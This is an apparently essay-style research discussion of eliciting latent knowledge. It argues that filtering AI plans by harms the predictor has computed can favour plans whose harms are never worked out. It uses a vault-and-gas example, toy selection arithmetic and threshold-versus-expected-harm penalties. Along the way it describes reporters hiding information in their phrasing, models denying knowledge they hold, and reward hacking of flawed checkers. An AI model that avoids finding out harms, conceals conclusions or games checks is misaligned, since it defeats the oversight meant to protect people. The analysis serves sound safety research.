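# Selection toward AI plans whose harmful consequences the predictor never works out

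## Predictors, planners and guarantees about what a model knows

Some AI safety proposals tie a system's duties to what it knows. Under such a proposal, a system that picks plans by forecasting their results must disclose or refuse any plan whose harm it has worked out. The rule does not cover harm the system never works out. People might tolerate this gap if the share of such harm stayed small and constant, but it may not. An intensive search for plans that pass the rule, or training that rewards passing it, could come to favor plans whose harm neither the system nor anyone else has worked out.

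Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the natural research problem for examining that worry. The aim is to get a trained model to report what it knows about the world, including facts its overseers cannot see. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published the standard statement of the problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in December 2021. The paper is built around a toy story about a diamond, and most later work uses its vocabulary.

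### The vault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators for keeping a diamond safe. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so they have an AI system operate them.

The core of the system is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A planner considers many action sequences, uses the predictor to get a video for each, scores the videos with another model that imitates human ratings, and executes the sequence with the best score. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search, but note that a more interesting planner would use learned shortcuts to decide which sequences to consider.

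The ratings depend on the video, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a recording scores the same as a plan that stops the thief. Extra cameras help somewhat, but sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat those too. The three researchers also dislike an arrangement in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Their alternative is to question the predictor. If it correctly forecasts the output of a hacked camera, it has presumably represented the hack internally, though this inference has limits. They attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers plain-language questions, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, the evaluators reject the plan, however good the video looks. A reply to the forum question *How is ARC planning to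 use ELK?* explicitly connects this approach to plan selection, explaining that ARC hopes to train systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose, with elicited knowledge informing the people's judgment.

Most of the effort since 2021 has gone into overcoming one obstacle. People can train the reporter only on situations they understand, and two very different reporters fit that training data equally well. The direct translator reads the predictor's internal variables and converts them into human terms. If the predictor keeps a variable for what sits at each point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. The two reporters give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, and their answers differ exactly when the camera footage misleads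 people.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the proposals into families and gives a counterexample for each family. One family rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that hides information for the second AI in its choice of phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check.

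Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later strengthened the case for this pessimism with a formal result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They considered training that rewards answers the evaluator judges correct. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some outside it. They proved that training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator, as long as the method doesn't favor some equally capable models over others.

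The contest and the theorem both concern which reporter training produces. Even if training produced the direct translator, it could translate only what the predictor has represented, so it would have nothing to report where the predictor never reached a conclusion.

### What ARC asks for

Christiano and colleagues start with an ordinary model trained to minimize some loss, which is a numerical score of its errors. They want a modified model that runs in similar time, does about as well on the original loss, and can also answer questions. The modified model must never give an answer that it "unambiguously" knows to be worse than another answer to the same question.

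A false answer breaks the guarantee only if the model knew better. The limit on running time also means that the reporter generally cannot run long investigations itself. It is meant to pass on the results of work that the predictor has done for other reasons.

So nearly everything hangs on "knows". The three researchers offer no formal definition and say they do not expect one until somebody solves the problem. What they have is a procedure. One person, the builder, proposes a training method, and another, the breaker, looks for a case in which the resulting model answers badly despite knowing better. To make a case of that kind convincing, the breaker should be able to show seven things about the fact in question, which they call Z:

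1. The question is plainly about something real, Z, in this case and in the relevant training examples.
2. The bad answer and the good answer are very different.
3. Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people can judge Z for themselves, if that lowered its loss.
5. Z matters to the training loss. Had Z been different, the model's possible outputs would have ranked very differently.
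6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and this tracking helps to explain the model's low loss.
7. On the particular input at issue, that same feature earns the model a lower loss than it would get in a world where the bad answer was the right one.

A plan might remove the diamond and leave a fake. Without the fake, the camera would have shown a bare pedestal, so a predictor that ignored the fake would forecast the wrong video, and training would correct it. The fake therefore affects the loss, and every other item on the list follows fairly easily.

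A different kind of hypothetical plan shows how much the loss criterion matters. This plan protects the diamond by flooding the vault with inert gas. The thieves cannot breathe, so they give up, and the camera shows the real diamond on its pedestal. But the gas also leaks through a ventilation duct into a service corridor that no sensor covers, and it suffocates a guard on duty there. Over the period the predictor has to forecast, the video is the same whether the guard lives or dies.

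The gas plan meets most of the early criteria. "Is the guard alive?" is a clear question with two very different answers, and people know what suffocation does. It is also the kind of question the guarantee is meant to cover. Christiano and colleagues argue that straightforward questions may be enough for safety because whether people are alive and healthy should never be a borderline matter. But the guard's fate has no effect on the predictor's loss. A predictor that traces the gas into the corridor and one that stops at the vault door make the same forecast and get the same score. In a passage on a different point, about which of the predictor's variables a reporter should use, the three researchers remark that once the predictor has its video it "has no reason to think further". For the same reason, it has no need to work out what happens to the guard.

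The predictor may still have learned a lot about guards and gas from other cases, in which someone collapsed in view of a camera and the video changed accordingly. It could then be able to work out that the guard dies, and only lack any pressure to do so on this input. A case that meets all seven criteria is a strong counterexample, but the criteria are not meant as necessary conditions. Someone could still insist that a model with every premise "knows" the conclusion, but I think most speakers would agree that this goes against ordinary usage, since a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

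### Computed and uncomputed harm

A computed harm is a harmful consequence that the predictor works out while evaluating the plan. An uncomputed harm is one that the predictor could have worked out from the information it has, but did not. Harm that nobody could have predicted from that information is neither.

Suppose the predictor's inputs include a floor plan that shows the duct and a roster that puts a guard in the corridor. If the predictor works out that gas will travel through the duct and kill the guard, the harm is computed. If it never combines the two inputs, the harm is uncomputed. If the roster shows an empty corridor but the guard has gone there anyway, no further computation would have revealed the danger.

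"Could have worked out" needs a limit on computation, or it covers far too much. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which a model might in principle decrypt but never will in practice. If the only sign of the guard were in such a message, it would be fairer to call the death unforeseeable. With a floor plan and a roster, however, the inference takes only a few steps.

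Friedl and colleagues make a similar distinction using two football referees. The first trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and makes a wrong offside call because of one of their rare errors. Nobody in that position could have done better. The second has linesmen who are always right, but ignores them because he believes they have taken bribes, and gets the call wrong despite having all the relevant information. The gas case differs from both because the predictor has sufficient information and an accurate picture of the world, but fails to carry out an inference.

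Their formal framework excludes this possibility by assumption. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one given the agent's model of the world and its observations, whether or not anything has calculated that probability. If the floor plan, the roster and the predictor's model together imply a 97% chance that the guard dies, then "the guard is fine" is dishonest by this definition, even from a predictor that never considered the corridor. The definition is thus stricter than a requirement to report honestly the conclusions already reached. But a footnote adds that all agents "make optimal use of their world models", and for such agents the two standards coincide. *Is ELK enough?* provides a precedent for the idea that they might differ, describing plans that contain all the information needed to locate the diamond, and predictors that nonetheless lead to the answer "Yes" wherever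 it is.

Experimental work has mostly dealt with conclusions that a model has reached. *MechELK* (2026) defines a model as having latent knowledge when a linear function of its internal activations at some layer scores the right answer above every alternative. Such a function should find no trace of a death that the predictor never worked out, though the boundary is slightly imprecise because a linear function can do some combining of its own. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but, when asked directly, denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to extract the secret was to supply the opening words of a reply and let the model complete it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes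 such tests harder by presenting a model that withholds what it can work out about vulnerabilities in code and resists the elicitation methods tried on it, although its written reasoning shows evidence of the withheld solution.

The line between computed and uncomputed harm is not always clear. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the difficulty of telling a model's beliefs apart from its other representations. A predictor might represent a guard suffocating as a possibility and then dismiss it, and a reporter that announced every such possibility would be useless. A predictor may also have worked out that the corridor fills with gas but not that anyone is in it. On the definitions above, the guard's death is still uncomputed in that case, although the predictor could compute it in one more step.

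### Three results of a penalty

A computed-conclusions guarantee is a promise that the system will disclose, or refuse to act on, every harm it has worked out. It does not cover harms the system hasn't worked out. Suppose developers implement this promise as a penalty that lowers a plan's score whenever the predictor has computed that the plan will hurt someone.

The hope is that this leads to safer plans. If the predictor works out that the gas will reach the guard, the planner rejects that plan and chooses one that clears the corridor first or uses no gas.

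The system might also hide what it has worked out. The predictor computes the death, but the reporter answers that everyone is safe. ELK research mainly tries to prevent this failure, and concern about it has grown since 2021. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that penalties for bad behavior could produce models that "simply try harder to avoid being penalized", and that recent evidence has made this look more likely.

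It is also possible that the predictor never works out the harm. The planner chooses the gas plan, the predictor's evaluation ends at the vault door, and the reporter truthfully has no death to report. This resembles willful blindness in law, which means deliberately avoiding a fact one suspects so as not to be held to know it, but here neither suspicion nor intent is required. It takes only a process that keeps whatever scores well, because a plan whose harm is never worked out scores exactly as well as an otherwise equivalent harmless plan. A lie detector would find nothing because the reporter is not lying. The following sections examine this outcome. The 2021 report does not discuss it and explicitly sets aside "the incentives of powerful optimizers", among other topics.

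The charge that such a guarantee undermines itself needs careful wording. If the guarantee holds perfectly, the reporter discloses every computed harm and the planner drops every plan that has one. Any harmful plan that remains must then involve harm that was not computed or could not be foreseen. This alone is no cause for alarm, because it is true by definition.

The guarantee undermines itself if the rule makes the chosen plan more likely to carry an uncomputed harm as optimization grows, whether because the planner compares more candidates or because training against the penalty runs longer. A rise in that likelihood is not enough to blame the rule, since a planner that compares a million plans may well choose a stranger and more dangerous one than a planner that compares ten, even without the rule. One would have to show that the rule gives plans with uncomputed harms an advantage they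 would not otherwise have, or that training under it leads the predictor to work out fewer harms than it otherwise would. In the vault example, the question is whether plans like the gas plan win more often as optimization grows, so that the guarantee still holds literally but protects the guard less.

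## How rejecting known harms changes which plans are chosen

A filter is a rule that rejects a plan when the predictor has computed that the plan is harmful. Its detection rate is the share of harmful plans whose harm the predictor computes. Plans like the gas plan win if the planner picks high-scoring plans, the filter misses some harmful plans, and something makes harmful plans score well.

### Ten thousand plans

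The numbers in this example are invented. A planner has 10,000 candidate plans for protecting the diamond, and 1,000 of them would hurt someone. None of the harmful plans aims to hurt people, but they save time by skipping precautions. A plan that doesn't clear the corridor first can release the gas sooner, so it stops more thieves and scores higher. As a result, 90 of the 100 highest-scoring plans are harmful, compared with a tenth of the full list. Christiano and colleagues similarly expect subtle manipulation of people to be rare unless someone selects actions very carefully.

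Suppose the predictor computes the harm in 90% of harmful plans and never predicts harm from a harmless one. In the top group, the filter rejects 81 of the 90 harmful plans, leaving 9 harmful plans and 10 harmless ones. A planner that picks at random from these 19 gets a harmful plan 47% of the time, down from 90% without the filter.

The filter has roughly halved the risk of choosing a harmful plan. But every remaining harm is one the predictor did not work out, and the chance of picking a plan with such a harm has risen from 9% to 47%, because the same nine plans now belong to a much smaller group. Auditing a random sample of the 9,100 plans that passed on the full list would not help much, since only 100 of them, or about 1%, are harmful.

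The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless plans. The filter leaves the harmless plans alone and keeps only the harmful plans that the predictor missed, so

odds of harm after filtering = odds before × (1 − detection rate).

In the example the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 0.9 to 1, and 0.9/1.9 is 47%. Other detection rates give the following results for the same top group:

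| Detection rate | Harmful plans left, on average | Share of survivors that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90% |
| 50% | 45 | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 8% |

A predictor that works out half of all harms barely helps, because the chosen plan was already very likely to be harmful. For only 1% of chosen plans to be harmful, the predictor would have to detect about 99.9% of harms.

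The 47% also depends on the misses being spread among the harmful plans. If all 90 used the same shortcut, the predictor might compute the harm in all of them or in none. If it had a 90% chance of computing the harm, the filter would usually remove all 90, and the planner would choose a harmful plan only 9% of the time. Without a filter, the chance of choosing a plan with an uncomputed harm is also 9%. The filter raises that chance only when the top group includes several kinds of shortcut and the predictor works out the harm from some but not others.

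How far the risk can climb depends on how much the optimization can respond to the filter. There are four stages:

1. The planner filters a fixed list of plans once.
2. The planner searches more candidates and takes the best one that passes.
3. Developers train the planner against the filter, so that it comes to propose plans that pass.
4. The same training signal also changes the predictor.

### Filtering a fixed list once

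Suppose the planner ranks a fixed list and takes the highest plan that passes the filter, and the filter never rejects a harmless plan. If the top plan is harmless, the planner takes it, as it would have without the filter. If the top plan is harmful, either the filter misses it and nothing changes, or the filter rejects it and the planner takes the next plan that passes. That plan may be harmful too, but the filter has not turned a harmless choice into a harmful one. The same holds if the planner picks at random, which amounts to shuffling the list first.

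The filter can still make the harm worse. Suppose the top plan uses a spray that would give the guard a rash, and the predictor works this out. The filter rejects that plan and passes the next one, the gas plan, whose harm the predictor never works out, so the result is a death instead of a rash. In the 10,000-plan example, the filter increases the expected damage if uncomputed harms are on average more than about 2.1 times as bad as computed ones. It isn't obvious whether the filter increases or reduces expected damage in practice. Large harms tend to leave more traces for a predictor to detect, but harms that come about in unusual ways may be both severe and easy to miss.

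A single round of filtering can raise the chance of harm only through false alarms. They add a term to the rule, so the odds of harm after filtering are the odds before, times (1 − detection rate), divided by (1 − false alarm rate). A forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, applies the same arithmetic to whole AI systems. In its example, 90% of the systems that developers train are misaligned, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. Developers who discard each system that fails and train another until one passes end up with an aligned system half the time. Similarly, a false alarm rate of 10% leaves 9 harmful and 9 harmless plans in the top group.

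A false alarm can make an individual choice worse by rejecting a harmless top-ranked plan, so that the gas plan is chosen instead. But the filter raises the average risk only if it rejects harmless plans more often than harmful ones. That would be surprising across the whole list, but less so in the top group. A safe plan there might involve moving people through the building while gas is flowing, which gives the predictor more possible harms to flag than a plan that ignores the people.

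### Searching more candidates

However long the list of plans is, a filter that never rejects a harmless plan leaves the chosen plan at least as likely to be harmless as it would be without the filter. But the risk of choosing a harmful plan can rise as the list grows, with or without the filter.

Suppose the scores of harmless plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the shortcut moves the curve for harmful plans up by 2. As before, a tenth of the candidates are harmful and the predictor computes 90% of the harms. The planner draws candidates until one passes the filter and reaches a minimum score.

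| Minimum score | Candidates drawn, on average | Chance that the plan is harmful | Same minimum score, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 40 | 20% | 71% |
| 3 | about 360 | 57% | 93% |
| 4 | about 3,900 | 89% | 99% |

The filter lowers the odds of harm in every row, but it divides them by ten only once, while each step up in score raises them again. Developers who search harder because they trust the filter could therefore end up worse off than with no filter. For example, choosing a plan that scores 4 with the filter is riskier (89%) than choosing one that scores 2 without it (71%).

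All of this assumes that harmful plans keep their advantage at the highest scores. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives exact formulas for a similar problem, in which a system draws many answers and submits one that an imperfect check accepts. If the system submits a random accepted answer, its success rate levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct. If it submits the highest-scoring one, the rate approaches the share that are correct at the very top of the score range. In the bell-curve model, the corresponding share of harmless plans shrinks toward zero. If harmless plans reached the top scores as often as harmful ones, a longer search would not have this effect. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that redrawing until an answer passes a check cannot lower the check's rate of wrong acceptances.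 When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Decision analysts know a version of this as the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. In the paper's illustration, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser is disappointed by that much on average. In the vault, the score leaves out uncomputed harm, so a planner that picks the highest score is partly selecting for plans whose harm was left out.

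A plan can be a good choice even if it turns out worse than predicted. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse lies in an overly optimistic estimate, not in the decision. A wider search produces worse plans only if something besides this overestimation goes wrong.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. This is essentially the optimizer's curse. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the link between the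 proxy and the goal, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection, so a wider search is enough to cause them.

Extremal Goodhart is more worrying for a filter than regressional Goodhart. A filter that catches 90% of harmful plans among ordinary ones may catch only 50% among the strange ones that reach the top, and then 82% of the surviving top group is harmful instead of 47%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that Bayesian corrections can deal with regressional Goodhart fairly well, but extremal Goodhart involves a sharp change in behavior and is harder to anticipate.

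The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. It finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed, but if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. This is closer to the vault example, where skipping the evacuation both raises the score and kills the guard.

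The best recent evidence on search comes from *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), which studied simulated robots that plan by scoring 256 variations on an action sequence. The variations are centered on a policy that imitates past behavior, and a small network trained on preference labels scores them. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One scorer learned from 300 human comparisons and agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back from training. The arm opened the drawer in 20 of 20 runs with gentle search, which gives weight to many of the variations, whereas it never did with hard search, which puts almost all the weight on the top-scoring one. Hard search with a perfect scorer did better than the imitation policy, so the learned scorer caused the failure.

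Bakshi and Bose also found why the usual check, accuracy on held-back comparisons, didn't reveal the problem. Another drawer scorer got 88% of these comparisons right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true value of the sequences the planner was choosing among. A detection rate measured on ordinary plans could be misleading in the same way. As real performance fell, the scorer's own estimate rose in some settings, which the researchers interpreted as extremal Goodhart, and fell in others, which they interpreted as the optimizer's curse. On a window-opening task, though, harder search helped regardless of how many labels the scorer had learned from.

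Other planning experiments from November 2026 had mixed results. *CriticJEPA* (2026) finds that, in a simulated maze, optimizing a plan further mainly improved the model's score, not the outcome. It also distinguishes ranking given plans from guiding a search toward better ones, so a predictor good enough to filter a fixed list may still guide a search poorly. According to *Search or Scoring?* (2026), when prediction errors are large, the highest-scoring of many candidates is mostly the most overrated one. But *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) finds that several planners were all overoptimistic by nearly the same amount, with no evidence that its gradient-based planner exploited the model's errors more than random sampling did.

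None of these systems had a separate harm filter. They show that searching against an imperfect evaluator sometimes, but not always, goes badly wrong.

### Training the planner against the filter

Training changes which plans the planner proposes, so the argument from a fixed list no longer applies. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* considers a case where a slight change is enough to get a misaligned system past a misalignment test. If the training objective penalizes failing the test, the post's guess is that developers end up with an aligned system about 10% of the time, the same as with no test, instead of 50%. Training would mostly turn detectably misaligned systems into undetectably misaligned ones. The post describes this as not quite a mathematical result, since it depends on the path that training takes.

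A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the contrast is too simple. Ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment, and some of these are better used in training and others held in reserve. Some cases also fall in between, such as when developers decide what to try next by looking at what passed before.

Training might undo the effect of filtering the 10,000 plans. Suppose the penalty eliminates plans with computed harms right away, and each round of training makes the remaining shortcut plans 1.5 times as common relative to harmless plans. The planner starts with 100 harmful plans and 9,000 harmless ones, so about 1% are harmful. After 10 rounds, 39% of its proposals are harmful, and after 20 rounds, 97% are. With no filter, the figures would be 86% and over 99%. Detecting 90% of the harmful plans therefore delays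 their spread by a little under six rounds.

The delay has some value, but the filter also changes the kind of harm. Without the filter, at most a tenth of the planner's proposals would carry an uncomputed harm, however long training lasted, whereas with it nearly all of them eventually do. The filter itself therefore makes uncomputed harm more common as training continues, which is what the charge that it undermines itself requires. After 20 rounds, the filter has increased the expected damage if uncomputed harms are more than about 3% worse than computed ones.

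The calculation assumes that the planner already proposes some plans with uncomputed harms, that those plans score better than harmless ones, and that a plan that passes once will keep passing. The last assumption is the most open to dispute. If misses were random, the filter would catch a given shortcut nine times in ten, and a large enough penalty would make the shortcut score worse on average than a harmless plan. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theory of training with random errors of this sort. In that theory, training favors good outputs as long as the check accepts them at a higher rate than bad ones. For a harm filter, this means the detection rate must exceed the false alarm rate. The gas plan is different because the predictor can miss its harm every time.

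Experiments with language models support the distinction. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Random errors and consistent rejections of correct answers only slowed learning. Consistent acceptance of wrong answers, the counterpart of a missed harm, did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, its rate of wrong acceptances climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code with an arbitrary number as the result, and accuracy collapsed. However, a behavior that triggered wrong acceptances tended to die out if it was rare at the start and went with bad answers.

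Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same weak checkers to choose among 32 answers and to train a small model on school mathematics. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random cut the gain from selection to 57% of the gain with a perfect checker, while the two training runs kept 91% and 106%. A checker that tested only the format of an answer made selection useless. In training it preserved 16% to 30% of the gain, and the model learned to get the format right 97% of the time. Random gaps in a filter are therefore mainly a problem for selection, but training can teach a model to exploit a consistent gap.

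The gap can be subtler than a magic word. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which reasons mattered, but they rewarded the model using a flawed check that tested only whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, for example by citing eight features when three settled the decision. Its score on the flawed check ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact measure raised the true score to 0.871. The flawed check did damage in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied.

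By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on software tests whose gaps had arisen naturally. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of its three families, and it drifted down in one. The theory of random errors predicts this result for a check that is lenient but still informative. However, the averages hid that close to half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks where a static analysis could have predicted the problem.

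The faults that researchers plant are consistent and easy to trigger, so those experiments are closer to a worst case than a typical one. A predictor's uncomputed harms could resemble either planted or natural faults, but harms that never affect the forecast look more like planted ones, because the same kind of plan would escape rejection each time.

### When training reaches the predictor

The detection rates so far assume a fixed predictor. If the penalty can also change the predictor's parameters, training can reduce it either by making the planner propose less harmful plans or by making the predictor compute fewer harms. Suppose training lowers the detection rate from 90% to 50%. By the odds rule, the harmful share of the original top group's survivors rises from 47% to 82%, even though the plans haven't changed. At a detection rate of zero, the share returns to 90%, and the computed-conclusions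 guarantee still holds.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this type of causal failure metric manipulation, and give the example of a teacher who raises grades without teaching the students anything. This failure could leave people worse off than if there had been no penalty. Without the penalty, the predictor would have kept computing 90% of the harms, and people could have asked the reporter about them before approving a plan.

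This stage needs stronger assumptions than the others. The training signal has to reach the predictor, either because the components share parameters or because developers train them together. The conclusion that the predictor stops drawing must also be one that the rest of its forecast doesn't depend on, like the guard's death in the gas plan. And training has to lead to dropping that conclusion more easily than to choosing a safer plan, which depends on when a penalty makes it an advantage not to work out the harm.

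In the basic ELK design, the reporter shares the predictor's internal computation, so a penalty on reported harm could also change the predictor unless developers blocked it. Christiano and colleagues warn against letting the reporter learn quickly by sharing parameters with the predictor, but for a different reason, which is that this could favor the human simulator. The training experiments with faulty checkers don't test whether a penalty would change the predictor, because the checkers stayed fixed while the models learned.

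## When a penalty makes it profitable not to find out

The detection rates so far describe how often a predictor works out a harm. Some planners can influence whether it does. Before committing to a plan, a planner may be able to run a longer simulation, look up the guard roster or ask the predictor another question. Training that rewards high scores will encourage these steps if they raise the score and discourage them if they lower it. Whether a planner learns to investigate therefore depends largely on how the penalty treats a plan whose risks nobody has examined.

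### A plan worth 15 points

Suppose a plan is worth 15 points and has a 10% chance of doing 100 points of harm. The system can run a free check that always reveals whether the harm will occur. If it drops the plan, it scores zero.

A threshold penalty deducts the 100 points only when the system has concluded that harm will occur. A system that doesn't check for harm hasn't concluded this, so it runs the plan and scores 15. If it does check, nine times in ten it finds no harm and still scores 15, but one time in ten it finds harm, drops the plan and scores zero. Checking therefore lowers its average score by 1.5 points, to 13.5, even though no points are deducted for the check itself.

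An expected-harm penalty deducts the probability of harm times its size, whether or not the system has examined the risk. The unchecked plan now loses 10 points and scores 5. Checking still scores 13.5, which is 8.5 points more, because the deduction disappears if the check finds no harm and the system drops the plan if the check finds some.

The two rules can have opposite effects even when the check is imperfect. The table also includes a weaker check, which finds half of all harms and never raises a false alarm.

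| Check | Average score, threshold penalty | Average score, expected-harm penalty | Chance that the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 10% |
| Finds half of harms | 14.25 | 9.25 | 5% |
| Finds every harm | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0% |

Better checks lower the score under the threshold penalty and raise it under the expected-harm penalty. The expected-harm scores equal people's average gain after subtracting the harm. Under the threshold penalty, the system gets its best score from the option that is worst for people.

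To generalize, let q be the probability of harm, v the value of the plan and L the size of the harm, with L greater than v. Under the threshold penalty, the system gets v if it doesn't look and (1 − q)v on average if it does, so it gains qv by not looking. Under the expected-harm penalty, it gets v − qL if it doesn't look and (1 − q)v if it does, so it gains q(L − v) by looking. This assumes v is greater than qL, so that the system would carry out the plan unchecked. If qL is greater than v, the system would drop the unchecked plan, and it gains (1 − q)v by looking because it can then carry out the plan if it turns out to be harmless.

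The size of the harm doesn't appear in qv, so a harsher threshold penalty doesn't encourage the system to look for harm. If developers raise the deduction from 100 points to 1,000, the system still gains 1.5 points by not looking, because it never incurs the deduction. It either doesn't know about the harm or drops the plan.

A good harmless alternative reduces what the system gains by not finding out. If the alternative is worth w points, the gain is only q(v − w). An alternative worth 12 points lowers it from 1.5 points to 0.3. The gain therefore grows with the amount of performance that precautions sacrifice.

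The gain from not looking also grows with the probability of harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, 90% of the plans in the top group were harmful. For a 15-point plan from that group with no fallback, not looking earns 15 points and looking earns 1.5 on average. So the threshold penalty discourages looking most strongly where search has concentrated the harmful plans, unless the predictor has already concluded that plans of this type are dangerous.

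### Why a calibrated probability gives no reward for ignorance

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 10% happen 10% of the time. When a calibrated system runs the perfect check, its estimated probability of harm rises to 100% one time in ten and otherwise falls to zero, so the average is still 10%. With the weaker check, the estimate rises to 100% one time in twenty and otherwise falls to about 5.3%, which also averages 10%.

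This holds for any investigation. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) states it as the condition that the expected probability after the evidence equals the probability before it. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* concludes that nobody can design an investigation that they should expect, on average, to make them more confident of a fixed proposition.

A penalty proportional to the probability therefore has the same average whether the system looks or not, as long as it runs the plan either way. In the example, that average is 10 points. But looking lets the system drop the plan when the penalty would be large. This avoids 10 points of penalty on average and gives up 1.5 points of plan value, for a net gain of 8.5 points.

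A threshold penalty is zero when the predicted probability of harm is 0% or 10%, and applies in full at 100%. So any check that sometimes moves the probability from 10% to 100% can only raise the average penalty.

In a classic 1967 result, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer's puzzle about why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

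Good's proof compares two orders of doing the same calculation. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each possible result, while someone who doesn't look has to choose one act for all of them. Under the expected-harm penalty, running the 15-point plan contributes 13.5 points from the harmless cases and −8.5 from the harmful ones, and dropping it contributes zero from both. Without looking, the system can have the better of the two totals, which are 5 and 0. If it looks, it can have the better contribution in each case, which gives 13.5 + 0. In symbols, with j standing for the acts and k for the results,

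Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The two sides are equal only when the same act is best whatever the system finds. If the harm subtracted 10 points instead of 100, the system would run the plan either way, so looking would gain nothing.

The threshold penalty violates one of the theorem's assumptions, so it doesn't refute the theorem. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof assumes that making the observation doesn't change the available acts or their consequences. His example of a violation comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier. Under the threshold penalty, the check uses no resources, but its result lowers the score for running a harmful plan from 15 to −85.

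The system can't ignore what it has learned. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that in the classical theory, information never has negative value because the agent can always ignore it. The paper also considers a more cautious agent, which uses a set of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value over that set. It shows that free information can hurt such an agent if the agent has to act on it. A filter imposes a similar obligation, because it removes a plan as soon as the predictor has computed the plan's harm.

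London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list several other known exceptions, including Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that information can leave people worse off because of how others respond to their acquiring it. A threshold penalty is arguably a response of this kind. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, go further and argue that Good's theorem may be false. They recommend gathering information before a decision only as a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

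The exception most relevant to a learned predictor concerns errors in reasoning. *Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth 2023) shows that Good's argument assumes agents are certain they will update their beliefs correctly, and that agents without this certainty can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose that whenever the predictor examines a plan that uses gas, it becomes convinced that someone will die, even if the plan is safe. Examining such plans then leads the system to drop good ones, so training could discourage examining them even under an expected-harm penalty.

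### Checks designed to pass

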